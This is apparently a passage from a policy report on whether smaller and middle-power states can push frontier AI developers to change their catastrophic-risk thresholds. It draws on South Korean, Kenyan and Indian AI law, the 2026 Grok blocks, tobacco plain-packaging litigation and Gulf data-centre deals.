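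The letter explains why the EU should want to enforce the Act, while Leicht doubts whether it could keep doing so once Washington objected. American pressure varies, though. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that a weakened President Trump would be easier to persuade. The Commission can also threaten enforcement more credibly when it expects less retaliation.

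Leicht's objection also has more force against some demands than others. Questions about a hacked company in Europe place little burden on OpenAI, and an American official would struggle to portray them as an attack on American industry. An order to move a threshold would be a much greater burden and would depend on a technical judgement that the company could dispute. The letter identifies a weakness here, which is that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. It calls for the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including figures for computing power and test results. Until the EU can do so, the Commission would have to rely on a developer's own evidence when asking it to give up billions.

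## AI laws and service bans in states with smaller markets

Kenya, Malaysia and even South Korea cannot threaten a developer with the loss of a large part of its profit, as the EU can, so the worked example suggests that they would get paperwork or a local version of the product at best. Their two main tools are laws that set duties for AI companies and orders that block a service. So far, few of their laws impose binding duties on foreign developers. Blocks have brought concessions within weeks, but these concerned how a product behaves, not the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk.

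### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed count of these laws. It covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru, none of which hosts a frontier developer. The researchers chose the twenty for regional spread and for languages they could work in, then used a score of economic, military and diplomatic weight to check that the group covered a wide range. Because the sample isn't random, its percentages describe only these twenty jurisdictions. It leaves out Indonesia and Malaysia.

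The team looked for laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that define general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or address risks specific to it. From each one they extracted provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They coded who bears each duty and how much legal force it has, and recorded an absence wherever a full search of an area found nothing. They used an AI model to propose most of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

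When the mapping closed on 30 July 2026, it covered 101 instruments with 382 provisions. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of those 85 and Brazil 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none. The EU's lead is partly an effect of the method, because the researchers based their categories in part on the AI Act.

Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and only two of those apply to model developers, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law. According to the abstract of the paper that reports this count, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers, which contradicts the count. The discrepancy may arise because the Korean duty falls on "AI business operators", a category that includes both developers and companies that use their models. No jurisdiction besides these two imposes a binding evaluation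 duty on developers. Most evaluation provisions, binding or not, let organisations test themselves, and few define a passing result.

A government that wanted to regulate risk thresholds would also first have to identify the models that need them, and most of these instruments lack a definition that would help. Fifteen of the twenty binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI, and most of the definitions in the other documents describe what a model produces, such as text or images. Such definitions cover small image generators as well as frontier models. Only the EU and South Korea use a measure of the model itself, the computing power that went into training it.

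Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. A regulator can test for a capability before release, but it can punish a use only after someone has misused the model. None of the prohibitions specifies the level of capability at which it takes effect. One covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive cyber capabilities. Several jurisdictions address loss of control, but in incompatible ways. Ethics guidance in the United Arab Emirates says AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people, while India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions.

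Incident reporting has the most gaps. Ten jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Outside the EU, no law in force requires a model provider to report a serious AI incident.

Most of this is level 1 (deployment terms) on the five-level scale, because the duties fall on banks, platforms, public agencies and other users of AI. Schwab and colleagues suggest that governments may be deliberately choosing to regulate the organisations they can reach. Anton Leicht, the sceptic of EU enforcement, recommends roughly the same approach for middle powers.

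Governments can compel more than the 22% figure suggests. Japan has no binding provisions, but an expert told the researchers that Japanese companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Japan's guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires tests before release and again after a major update. A frontier developer that wants to sell to a Japanese ministry has to supply evidence of those tests, which is influence at level 2 (disclosure and procedure). The figure will also soon be out of date. In November, *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) reported that Australia was moving to make risk assessment and incident reporting compulsory.

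### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has gone further than any other jurisdiction in the mapping except the EU. Its AI Basic Act and implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a note for exporters by the US International Trade Administration. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) describes South Korea as the first country to set formal safety requirements for frontier systems. The EU's duties already applied by then, though the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

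South Korea's safety duties apply to "high-performance" AI systems, which must be trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. According to Schwab and colleagues, the systems must also be state of the art and have severe enough potential effects. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore count as a systemic risk in the EU, unless its provider successfully argued otherwise, but would not be subject to these duties in South Korea.

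In September 2025 no Korean or foreign model met the compute threshold, according to The Asia Business Daily, although the government expected some to do so soon. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, criticises the threshold for catching so few models. For catastrophic risk, however, a short list helps a small regulator concentrate on the most capable models. California's SB 53 also uses a threshold of 10^26, so an American developer with a model above the Korean threshold has probably already written a safety framework and could meet South Korea's demands with little extra work.

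In South Korea, operators of high-performance systems may have to carry out a risk management plan and protect users throughout the system's life, then report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A draft notice would add incident management and reporting deadlines, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. A draft notice for these operators was still out for consultation when Schwab and colleagues wrote.

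These demands reach level 2 but not level 3 (which risks need a threshold), because the Act names no catastrophic danger. Schwab and colleagues find that it refers instead to risks in areas such as critical infrastructure, public health and financial stability. A developer could apparently comply without a threshold for biological weapons.

The Act covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. The government requires larger foreign companies without a Korean office to appoint a domestic representative. Under the draft decree, a company would need one if it had total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $750 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won (about $7.5 million) or a million daily users in South Korea, according to Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*. IAPP calls the threshold for reaching foreign companies "exceptionally high", but the largest American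 developers would easily meet it. A representative in Seoul can receive an order and pass on documents, but the ministry would still have no way to check what happens in a data centre in Texas. Its strongest threat would be to restrict access to the Korean market.

### The Kenyan and Nigerian bills

Kenya is considering broader duties in a bill by Senator Karen Nyamu, which the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) summarises. The bill had its first reading on 2 April 2026. It has not yet passed its second, according to the page *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* on Mzalendo, a parliamentary tracking site. The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Commissioner to sort AI systems into four classes of risk.

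Systems used in critical sectors such as health care, education and finance would be classified as high risk. Their providers and deployers would have to assess the risks and the effects on human rights before deployment, reduce the risks, keep documentation and secure the system. Because the classification depends on the sector, the same frontier model could be high risk in a hospital and low risk in a video game.

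The highest class, "unacceptable risk", covers systems that pose severe threats, and deploying one would normally be a crime. A Commissioner might be able to put a frontier model in this class. A government would then decide how much risk is too much, which the EU's Code and the Korean Act leave to the developer. But the decision would only keep the model out of Kenya, so it would count as level 1 influence.

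The Commissioner could inspect premises and records, demand information from providers and issue fines. The maximum fine for an offence is 5 million shillings, about $38,000 according to AlgeriaTech. In the worked example, reports and inspections cost the developer $15 million a year, nearly 400 times the maximum fine. The bill also allows prison sentences of up to two years, including for directors who knew of an offence and failed to exercise due diligence. This is a serious threat to a manager in Nairobi, but an executive in San Francisco is unlikely to be imprisoned.

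If a Kenyan hospital used a foreign model that made an error, the hospital would face liability first, and the developer would often be outside Kenyan jurisdiction, according to TechTrendsKE's *Kenya Draws a Line Around AI Use but Not Around Its Value* (2026). Local liability could still have some effect on developers, because a hospital that has to document a system's risks can refuse to buy from a company that won't explain them. That would be weak influence at level 2 and would depend on the hospital having another supplier.

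Nigeria's National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill of 2025 also addresses providers. Schwab and colleagues report that it would require them to assess risks and would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. It contains no prohibitions on general-purpose AI and no duty to report incidents, and it was still in committee when the mapping closed. Brazil and Chile have similar bills with mandatory duties for providers. Brazil's has been before its legislature for more than three years, and two experts expected Chile's to go no further in its current form.

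Kenya could also get help from a stronger regulator. Schwab and colleagues suggest that a country could record serious incidents under the same categories of harm as the EU's Code and share the records with the AI Office, which can demand information from a developer or restrict its model. This would give Kenyan evidence some weight with a company that can ignore a Kenyan fine. But the AI Office would decide whether to act, and because it enforces European law, it might do little about a harm that occurred only in Kenya.

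### The Grok blocks

Indonesia and Malaysia got concessions from xAI in January 2026 without passing a new AI law. People on X had used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexually explicit images of women and children without consent. Indonesia announced a temporary block on 10 January (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*). Malaysia followed that weekend, and the two were the first countries to block Grok (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). Both wanted xAI to prove that Grok had become much safer before they lifted the blocks (eWeek, *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban*).

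Users could easily get around the blocks by changing a setting or using a virtual private network, because internet providers enforced them through the domain name system, which translates web addresses into servers' numerical addresses. X therefore lost less traffic than it would have under a complete ban, but it still made promises to both governments.

Malaysia and the Philippines, which had also blocked Grok, restored access by the weekend of 24–25 January after X agreed to safety measures, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Indonesia's communications ministry announced a conditional return at the end of the month, after X committed in writing to "concrete steps" against misuse, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). X wrote that it had strengthened technical protections, restricted some features,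 tightened its policies and set up incident response procedures. VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* adds that the ministry would keep testing these measures and might block Grok again.

The best evidence on whether the changes were local comes from the Philippines, where xAI promised a version of Grok adapted to the country, with "total exclusion of pornographic content", according to The News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*. A local version is the outcome predicted in the worked example. In Indonesia, X promised to comply with national law, and the ministry described the technical protections without saying whether they also applied elsewhere. Even if X changed Grok worldwide, Indonesia and Malaysia could claim only part of the credit, because India was also pressing the company and the EU opened an investigation in late January.

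The main result is at level 1. There is also some influence at level 2, because X had to describe its safeguards to a ministry that intended to test them. The announced demands did not cover the capability thresholds that xAI had dropped from its draft framework five months earlier.

The Grok dispute was unusually favourable to the governments. X could meet their demands easily, and no company wants to defend sexual images of children. Officials could also check the results by typing requests into Grok. A demand about biological weapons would be much harder to enforce by blocking a service, because a ministry would need specialists and access to the model to find out whether the model had crossed a threshold. A model could also be dangerous while the developer was still testing it, before there was any service to block.

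Italy's action against ChatGPT in 2023 followed a similar course. At the end of March, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew the service from the country. OpenAI restored it on 28 April with an age check for Italian users, clearer privacy information and a form that let people in Europe keep their data out of training. These changes are at levels 1 and 2. Some spread beyond Italy, but mainly to other European countries, where regulators could have made the same demands under the same data protection law.

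### India's users

India has more than 1.4 billion people and is one of the largest markets for chatbots by number of users. In the Grok dispute, it got results, again at level 1, without blocking Grok. The IT ministry rejected X's first reply as inadequate and warned the company. By 11 January, X had accepted its mistake, promised to comply with Indian law and blocked about 3,500 pieces of content, according to government sources cited in LexisNexis' *X 'accepts its mistake', assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026).

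A country can have many users but supply little profit. Suppose India had 12% of the users of the developer in the worked example, but each brought in a sixth of the average profit. India would then supply 2% of the developer's profit, the same as Country M, which is too little to make moving a threshold worldwide worthwhile. If the developer expected Indian users to become as profitable as the average, 12% of its future profit would be at stake. Moving the threshold costs 10%, so it would be worthwhile if the developer thought a lasting ban was more than 83% likely. India's users therefore add most to its leverage when a company is counting on their future spending. But a ban would take a popular tool away from those users, so such a high probability is hard to believe.

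India doesn't appear to have used its market to win any concessions on catastrophic risk. Schwab and colleagues found twenty Indian provisions but only one binding instrument, a set of rules for online platforms from February 2026. Platforms that fail to act under these rules can lose their protection from liability for what users post. India's AI guidelines propose a national database where incidents could be reported without threat of penalty. Two guidelines from its computer emergency team set a six-hour deadline for reporting certain incidents, but none of India's reporting provisions applies to model providers.

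India may have other priorities. Schwab and colleagues note that much AI policy in the twenty jurisdictions aims to secure a share of AI's benefits through computing power, skills and models that work in local languages. A government that wants these from American companies has a reason not to threaten those companies. Trade agreements with the United States can also limit what a country may require by law.

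A smaller request would be for documents. Developers that signed the EU's Code already give the AI Office an unredacted safety framework and a report on each new model. Giving India copies would take almost no work, and the main drawback for developers would be the risk of a leak, so even a weak threat might be enough. Indian officials could then see where each developer had set its thresholds and question it about them, which would be influence at level 2.

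## Tobacco packaging rules in Uruguay and Australia

Small states have imposed strict health rules on much larger companies before. Uruguay, with 3.4 million people, made Philip Morris International cover 80% of each cigarette pack with health warnings, and Australia banned branding from packs. Philip Morris sued both governments and lost. Many other countries have since adopted similar rules.

Both governments regulated the packaging of tobacco sold in their own territory, which is level 1 (deployment terms) on the five-level scale. They could enforce these rules without any concession from the company. It is much harder to influence a risk threshold for an AI model this way, because a model can harm people in a country where nobody sells it.

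### Uruguay's two rules

In August 2008 Uruguay's health ministry limited each cigarette brand to one version. Abal Hermanos, Philip Morris's Uruguayan subsidiary, had sold Marlboro in red, gold, blue and mint versions and had to drop all but one. Uruguay had already banned words such as "light" and "mild", but officials thought the colours still led smokers to believe some versions were safer. In June 2009 a presidential decree enlarged the health warnings from 50% to 80% of the front and back of the pack. The ministry had considered 90% and apparently chose the lower figure to leave space for brand names.

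In 2010, Philip Morris's revenue excluding excise taxes was about two-thirds of Uruguay's GDP, which was about $40 billion. Its total revenue was about $68 billion, including roughly $40 billion in excise taxes that it passed on to governments.

The company stayed in Uruguay anyway. Abal closed its factory there in 2011, eliminating about 100 jobs, but its own accounting experts said it would have done so regardless of the rules. It kept selling cigarettes imported from Argentina. According to ICSID's *Award* (2016), which ended the dispute, Abal's gross profit was higher than before the rules in every year but one from 2009 to 2013.

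### The claim under the Swiss treaty

Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's rules in February 2010 through investor-state arbitration. Many investment treaties let a company from one country sue the other country's government over its treatment of the company's investments there. Arbitrators, usually three, hear the case and can order the government to pay compensation. Philip Morris International is American, but its Swiss subsidiaries brought the case under a 1988 treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. They filed it at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID) in Washington.

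The company wanted Uruguay to withdraw the rules and pay damages, or else pay at least $22.3 million plus interest. It argued that Uruguay had in effect expropriated its trademarks, and that the rules were arbitrary because the government had no evidence that they would work. In July 2016 the tribunal dismissed all the claims.

The tribunal rejected the expropriation claim for two reasons. First, a regulation can amount to expropriation only if it takes away most of an investment's value, and Abal's business as a whole was still profitable. Second, the rules were a valid use of Uruguay's "police powers", a state's authority to protect public order, health and morality without compensating those who lose money as a result. A state must use these powers in good faith, without discrimination and in proportion to its aim.

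On arbitrariness, the tribunal held that arbitrators should pay "great deference" to governments in matters such as public health. It did not decide whether the single-version rule had reduced smoking, because it only needed to establish that the rule was reasonable when Uruguay adopted it. Uruguay also did not have to conduct its own studies and could rely on the evidence behind the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. The tribunal considered this especially important for a country with limited technical and economic resources.

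The tribunal's reasoning about the 80% figure is most relevant to AI thresholds. The tobacco treaty says warnings should cover at least half of the main display areas and must cover at least 30%. The tribunal accepted that 80% was in one sense arbitrary, because Uruguay could equally have chosen 60% or 90%. But it reasoned that "some limit had to be set" and that the choice was largely up to the government. A government that set a numerical threshold for AI models in its own market could make the same argument. Its case would be weaker, though, because the tribunal relied on a strong scientific consensus that smoking kills, and there is no comparable consensus on where an AI threshold should be.

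Gary Born, one of the three arbitrators, disagreed with the majority on two points. In *Concurring and Dissenting Opinion*, Born (2016) objected first to how Uruguay's courts had treated Abal. The Supreme Court had upheld the tobacco law on the grounds that it did not let the ministry require warnings larger than 50%. The country's highest administrative court then upheld the 80% decree under the same law. Abal lost both cases on contradictory readings of the law and had nowhere left to bring its constitutional argument.

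Born also considered the single-version rule "manifestly arbitrary and disproportionate". No other country had such a rule, and the tobacco treaty did not call for one. The majority conceded that it was something of a "bright idea" with little research behind it, but still found it reasonable. Born did not object to the size of the warnings, which the treaty encouraged. A new rule on AI thresholds would be more like the single-version rule than the warning-size rule, because no treaty sets such thresholds.

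### The cost of defending the rules

The arbitration lasted almost six and a half years. Uruguay spent $10.3 million on it and Philip Morris spent $16.9 million. The tribunal ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million of Uruguay's costs and all of the tribunal's fees, so Uruguay paid about $3.3 million. Philip Morris's own costs and the $7 million came to almost $24 million, more than the $22.3 million it had claimed in damages.

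The company's spending on the case is hard to explain by its Uruguayan business alone. It would have needed a 76% chance of winning the full $22.3 million to break even, leaving aside interest and any costs it might recover. It may have hoped to get the rules withdrawn, or to deter other governments from copying them. A frontier developer could fight a small country's risk threshold for the same reasons, and might spend more on the dispute than it earned in that country.

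Uruguay had help from Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, which was "aiding their legal efforts", according to Henning's *Supporting Uruguay in their Fight Against Big Tobacco*. The Conversation's *Philip Morris gets its ash kicked in Uruguay* reports that neither side disclosed the amount, and that Uruguay had considered weakening the warnings before international health groups arrived. It argues that Uruguay would have lost without them. That can't be known for certain, but governments had reason to worry about the cost. Bloomberg and the Gates Foundation later set up a fund for other countries in the same position, starting with $4 million, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies. That would have covered about 40% of what Uruguay spent.

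### Australia's three cases

Australia's parliament passed the Tobacco Plain Packaging Act in November 2011, and the rules took effect in 2012. They ban logos, brand images and promotional text, and require graphic warnings on 75% of the front of the pack and 90% of the back. Tobacco companies challenged the Act in Australia's High Court, arguing that it took their property without compensation. The court dismissed the challenge in August 2012.

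Philip Morris had already given notice of an investment dispute in June 2011, through a subsidiary in Hong Kong, which had a treaty with Australia. The subsidiary served its formal notice of arbitration on the day the Act passed, according to IISD's *Corporate restructuring and abuse of rights*. But it had acquired the Australian business only in February 2011, after the government had announced its plan for plain packaging. In December 2015, about four and a half years after the first notice, the tribunal ruled that restructuring a company to bring a treaty claim over a foreseeable dispute was an abuse of rights. Australia won, but the tribunal did not decide whether plain packaging breached the treaty, so the Uruguayan award is a much better guide to how far governments may go.

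The third challenge was at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where only governments can bring cases. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia argued that plain packaging restricted trade and infringed trademark rules. *Addressing NCDs*, a commentary on health and trade law, cites the case as an example of companies encouraging governments to sue on their behalf. A WTO panel ruled for Australia in June 2018. Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed and lost in June 2020, according to the O'Neill Institute's *The final say on Australia's plain packaging law at the WTO*. The WTO found in both rulings that the law restricted trade no more than necessary to protect health and did not unjustifiably interfere with trademarks. The dispute lasted eight years and cost Australia millions of dollars.

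Plain packaging stayed in force in Australia while the investment and WTO cases continued, so the tobacco companies could not use those cases to delay the rules there. They had more success delaying rules in other countries.

### Delays in other countries

Governments sometimes delay, weaken or drop a rule for fear of a lawsuit, an effect lawyers call regulatory chill. New Zealand is the clearest example in tobacco packaging. In February 2013 its associate health minister, Tariana Turia, announced that the government would "wait and see what happens with Australia's legal cases", according to Tobacco Reporter's *Multinationals oppose plain packs plan but applaud ‘pragmatic’ postponement* (2013). Philip Morris welcomed the announcement.

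New Zealand took 53 months to complete its tobacco packaging law, compared with 18 in Australia, 20 in France, 22 in Ireland and 35 in the United Kingdom, according to a University of Otago summary of research by Eric Crosbie and George Thomson. The lawsuits probably don't explain the whole delay. By 2014 at the latest, New Zealand officials were saying that the bill complied with the country's trade obligations. The governing centre-right party had also been cautious about the policy, and the lawsuits may have given it a convenient reason to wait. France and Ireland faced the same industry and moved almost as fast as Australia.

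Litigation can also delay regulations in poorer countries, even if the governments win. Kenya issued tobacco regulations in 2014, and its courts were still hearing challenges in 2017, when the Court of Appeal upheld the regulations, according to *Impact of the WHO FCTC on tobacco control*. Tobacco companies warned Namibia and Togo that planned packaging rules could breach trade or investment agreements, though it is hard to tell how much the warnings contributed to the delay in those countries.

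A delay like New Zealand's would do more damage to a rule on AI thresholds than to one on tobacco packaging. New Zealand finished almost three years later than it would have on Australia's timetable. In that time an AI developer can release several generations of models, and a threshold written before then may be of little use for the newest ones.

### How plain packaging spread

Four countries had plain packaging laws in November 2016, according to the Canadian Cancer Society's *Tobacco plain packaging catching on worldwide* (2016). By November 2025, 27 countries and territories had them, including Uruguay, according to the Society's *More countries now require tobacco plain packaging and graphic health warnings*. Two of these, Iceland and Syria, will not require plain packaging until 2027. Large warnings have spread further, with 130 countries and territories requiring them to cover at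 least half of the pack on average, up from 24 in 2008.

The legal victories probably helped plain packaging spread, but it is difficult to say how much. The Canadian Cancer Society predicted that the WTO ruling of 2020 would lead more countries to adopt it. But on the Society's list, fifteen countries joined Australia between 2016 and 2020, and only nine more places did so in the following five years. The rise between 2016 and 2020 came after the first Australian and Uruguayan wins, but France, Ireland and the United Kingdom had begun work on their laws before those cases ended.

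The rules spread because governments copied one another, not through the Brussels effect. Philip Morris could cheaply print a different pack for each country, so it had no reason to use Australian packs elsewhere. The United States, the company's home country, has not adopted large picture warnings and ties for last in the Canadian Cancer Society's ranking of 212 countries and territories by warning size.

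### Which conditions hold for AI models

The table compares cigarette packs with two possible targets of AI regulation: a service that people use within the country and a developer's threshold for catastrophic risk.

| Condition | Cigarette packs | AI service used in the country | Threshold for catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state can stop sales that break the rule | Yes, in shops and at the border | Partly, since users can get around blocks | Only for models on sale there |
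| Officials can check compliance themselves | Yes, by measuring the pack | Sometimes, by typing requests | No, they need specialists and access to the model |
| The country can do without the product | Yes, and its people would be healthier | At a cost, which depends on the substitutes | At the same cost |
| Stopping sales removes most of the harm | Yes | Often | No |
| Each country that copies the rule protects its own people | Yes | Yes | Only if developers change what they do worldwide |

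Tobacco is therefore a good precedent for rules about how people use AI within a country, such as age checks or limits on sexual images, because one government can act alone and others can copy it. But enforcing such rules takes continual work. Mailhos, a competitor of Abal, got around Uruguay's single-version rule by launching "alibi brands", which could replace its banned versions. Lawyers told the ministry that it could not prosecute under the existing law. A company could find similar gaps in an AI rule, and these would be harder to detect than a new cigarette brand.

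Catastrophic AI risk differs from tobacco mainly in where the harm occurs. If Philip Morris had left Uruguay, Uruguayans would have bought fewer of its cigarettes and, apart from smuggling, its sales in Argentina would not have harmed them. Banning a frontier model that was good at hacking would not protect Uruguay in the same way, because a criminal could still steal the model abroad and use it to attack a hospital in Montevideo.

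To reduce the risk from a frontier model, Uruguay would need the developer to change its conduct abroad. A developer that refused to move its threshold could leave Uruguay, as it could leave Country M in the worked example, and keep training the same model. Uruguay never needed Philip Morris to change its conduct abroad, because the government's aim was served whether the company printed the warnings or lost the legal right to sell its packs in Uruguay.

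Similar rules from other governments would help only if those governments demanded more than the tobacco regulators did. If 27 countries each accepted a local version of a model, the developer could make 27 versions and keep its worldwide threshold. If they all refused local versions and each supplied 2% of the developer's profit, they could together threaten 54% of it, far more than the 10% that moving the threshold costs in the example. But they would have to act together, whereas each country could adopt plain packaging when it suited them, and it took thirteen years from Australia's start for 27 countries to do so.

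The tobacco treaty may be a more useful model for states with little technical capacity. Uruguay could defend its warnings with evidence that other countries had helped gather and guidelines it had helped write. An international agreement on how to test AI models could similarly help Kenya or Peru defend a threshold that they would otherwise have to justify with their own research. The agreement would still not give them access to a developer's models.

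Investment treaties could also expose governments to claims over AI rules, but the risk depends on what the developer owns in the country. Philip Morris had a subsidiary, a factory and registered trademarks in Uruguay. A developer that only sells access over the internet might struggle to show that it has a protected investment in the country. This would be much easier for a developer that had built a data centre there.

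## Hosting frontier data centres in the Gulf

A state that hosts a data centre can put more pressure on a developer than one that only buys its models, because it can cut off the electricity, seize the machines or refuse to let the site expand. Two Gulf states are becoming hosts on a very large scale. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building Stargate UAE, a data centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI will help to run. Saudi Arabia is building data centres through Humain, an AI company backed by its sovereign wealth fund.

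Hosting has already improved the UAE's access to American chips. But none of the published terms gives either country a say in how a developer tests models, sets risk thresholds or decides whether to release a model. Washington has held most of the bargaining power because it can withhold the chips, and the sites are of little use without them.

### What each country is building

Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt (GW) campus. It will have a capacity of 1 GW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and cost $30 billion. G42 leads the project and is an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 pays for the buildings, while OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle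 will operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*.

The site was not yet operating in early December 2026. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts (MW) were complete. G42's subsidiary Khazna was only starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. A year earlier, the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, had expected the first 200 MW to be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025).

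Stargate UAE therefore provides none of OpenAI's computing power yet. Its $30 billion budget is 6% of the $500 billion that Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches First Overseas Stargate AI Campus in UAE* gives for the whole Stargate programme, which roughly indicates its share of OpenAI's computing power once the full gigawatt is running. The true share is probably smaller, because OpenAI also uses data centres outside Stargate.

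Humain plans more than 6 GW of data centre capacity in Saudi Arabia. According to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), Humain was trying in September to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors and said construction was on schedule. At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, $2.5 billion would pay for about 83 MW, so most of the plan depends on further money from the Saudi state, lenders or customers. xAI is to be the first customer of a site of roughly 500 MW, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*. Humain has arranged to buy chips from AMD and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia, but all three companies are American, so using several suppliers gives it little protection from US export controls.

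### What the two sides agreed

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's US data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, The Straits Times reports. Particle.news describes the investment as matching, dollar for dollar, what the UAE spends on Stargate UAE. The UAE also accepted limits on who could use the campus. Only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers were to have access to its computing power, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

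Washington then approved chips much more slowly than the first announcements implied. A preliminary agreement allowed the UAE 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. G42 was to get 20% (100,000), and the rest were to go to American companies operating in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats these sales as part of "Compute Diplomacy", in which the Trump administration uses access to chips to build alliances.

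The UAE obtained much better terms in July 2026. Under a new Commerce Department rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), approved users can receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. These users include Emirati government agencies, G42, the cloud company Core42 and eight American companies, among them OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list and would have to apply. The rule's stated reasons include the UAE's part in the war against Iran and its investments in the United States, which the department values at more than $1 trillion.

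*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the UAE's additional eligibility for US export licence exceptions "a remarkable victory" for the country. Emirati companies can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments, and the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in exchange. The analysis also warns that the change removes limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres. According to a note by the law firm Covington, *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), exporters still need a licence to supply companies headquartered in China. They also need one if they know that the chips will be used to train models for such companies for use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

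The UAE can win concessions from the United States and has used this leverage to get chips. The July rule regulates who may receive and use the chips, but it has no provisions on risk thresholds, model release or testing the models that run on them.

OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Stargate UAE*, doesn't offer the host a role in these decisions either. It promises the UAE computing capacity, nationwide access to ChatGPT and help using AI in fields such as health care and education. At most, these are deployment terms, level 1 on the five-level scale. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* noted in 2025 that much about the deals was still undisclosed. They could therefore include a private clause on model safety, but the UAE's known demands have been about chips and access.

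### Who depends on whom once the site is built

In an obsolescing bargain, a host country gains leverage once a foreign company has sunk money into something it can't move, such as a mine. This applies less in Abu Dhabi, where the host's own company is paying for the immovable part of the data centre project.

| Part of the project | Can it leave the Gulf? | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power supply | No | The UAE |
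| Chips | Yes in principle, but they lose value within a few years | The UAE by seizing them, Washington by blocking replacements |
| OpenAI's workloads | Yes, if it has spare capacity elsewhere | OpenAI |
| Permission to import chips | Not applicable | Washington |

If OpenAI left, G42 would own specialised buildings that it could fill only with another approved user. The UAE's bargaining position may therefore weaken as it builds more data centres, whereas a state that hosts a foreign-owned mine usually gains bargaining power as more is built.

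The host's leverage also depends on the type of work done at the site. The Commerce Department describes the campus as a base for serving people within 2,000 miles without long delays, which suggests it will mainly run finished models for users (inference). If a developer has room at another data centre, it can send users' requests there, though answers will be slower. Training a new model is harder to interrupt and move because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. But the developer chooses where to start each training run, so a host that interfered with one would probably not get the next.

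Suppose the developer in the worked example gets 6% of its computing power from one host and would need a year to replace it. If its $20 billion profit fell in proportion, a cut-off would cost it $1.2 billion once, whereas a stricter worldwide threshold would cost it $2 billion every year. It would therefore refuse to move its threshold even if it was certain the host would carry out the threat. The loss could be greater if computing power was so scarce that the developer had to turn away its best customers. For its threat to work, a host would still need to supply a much larger share of the developer's computing power, or have a site that took many years to replace.

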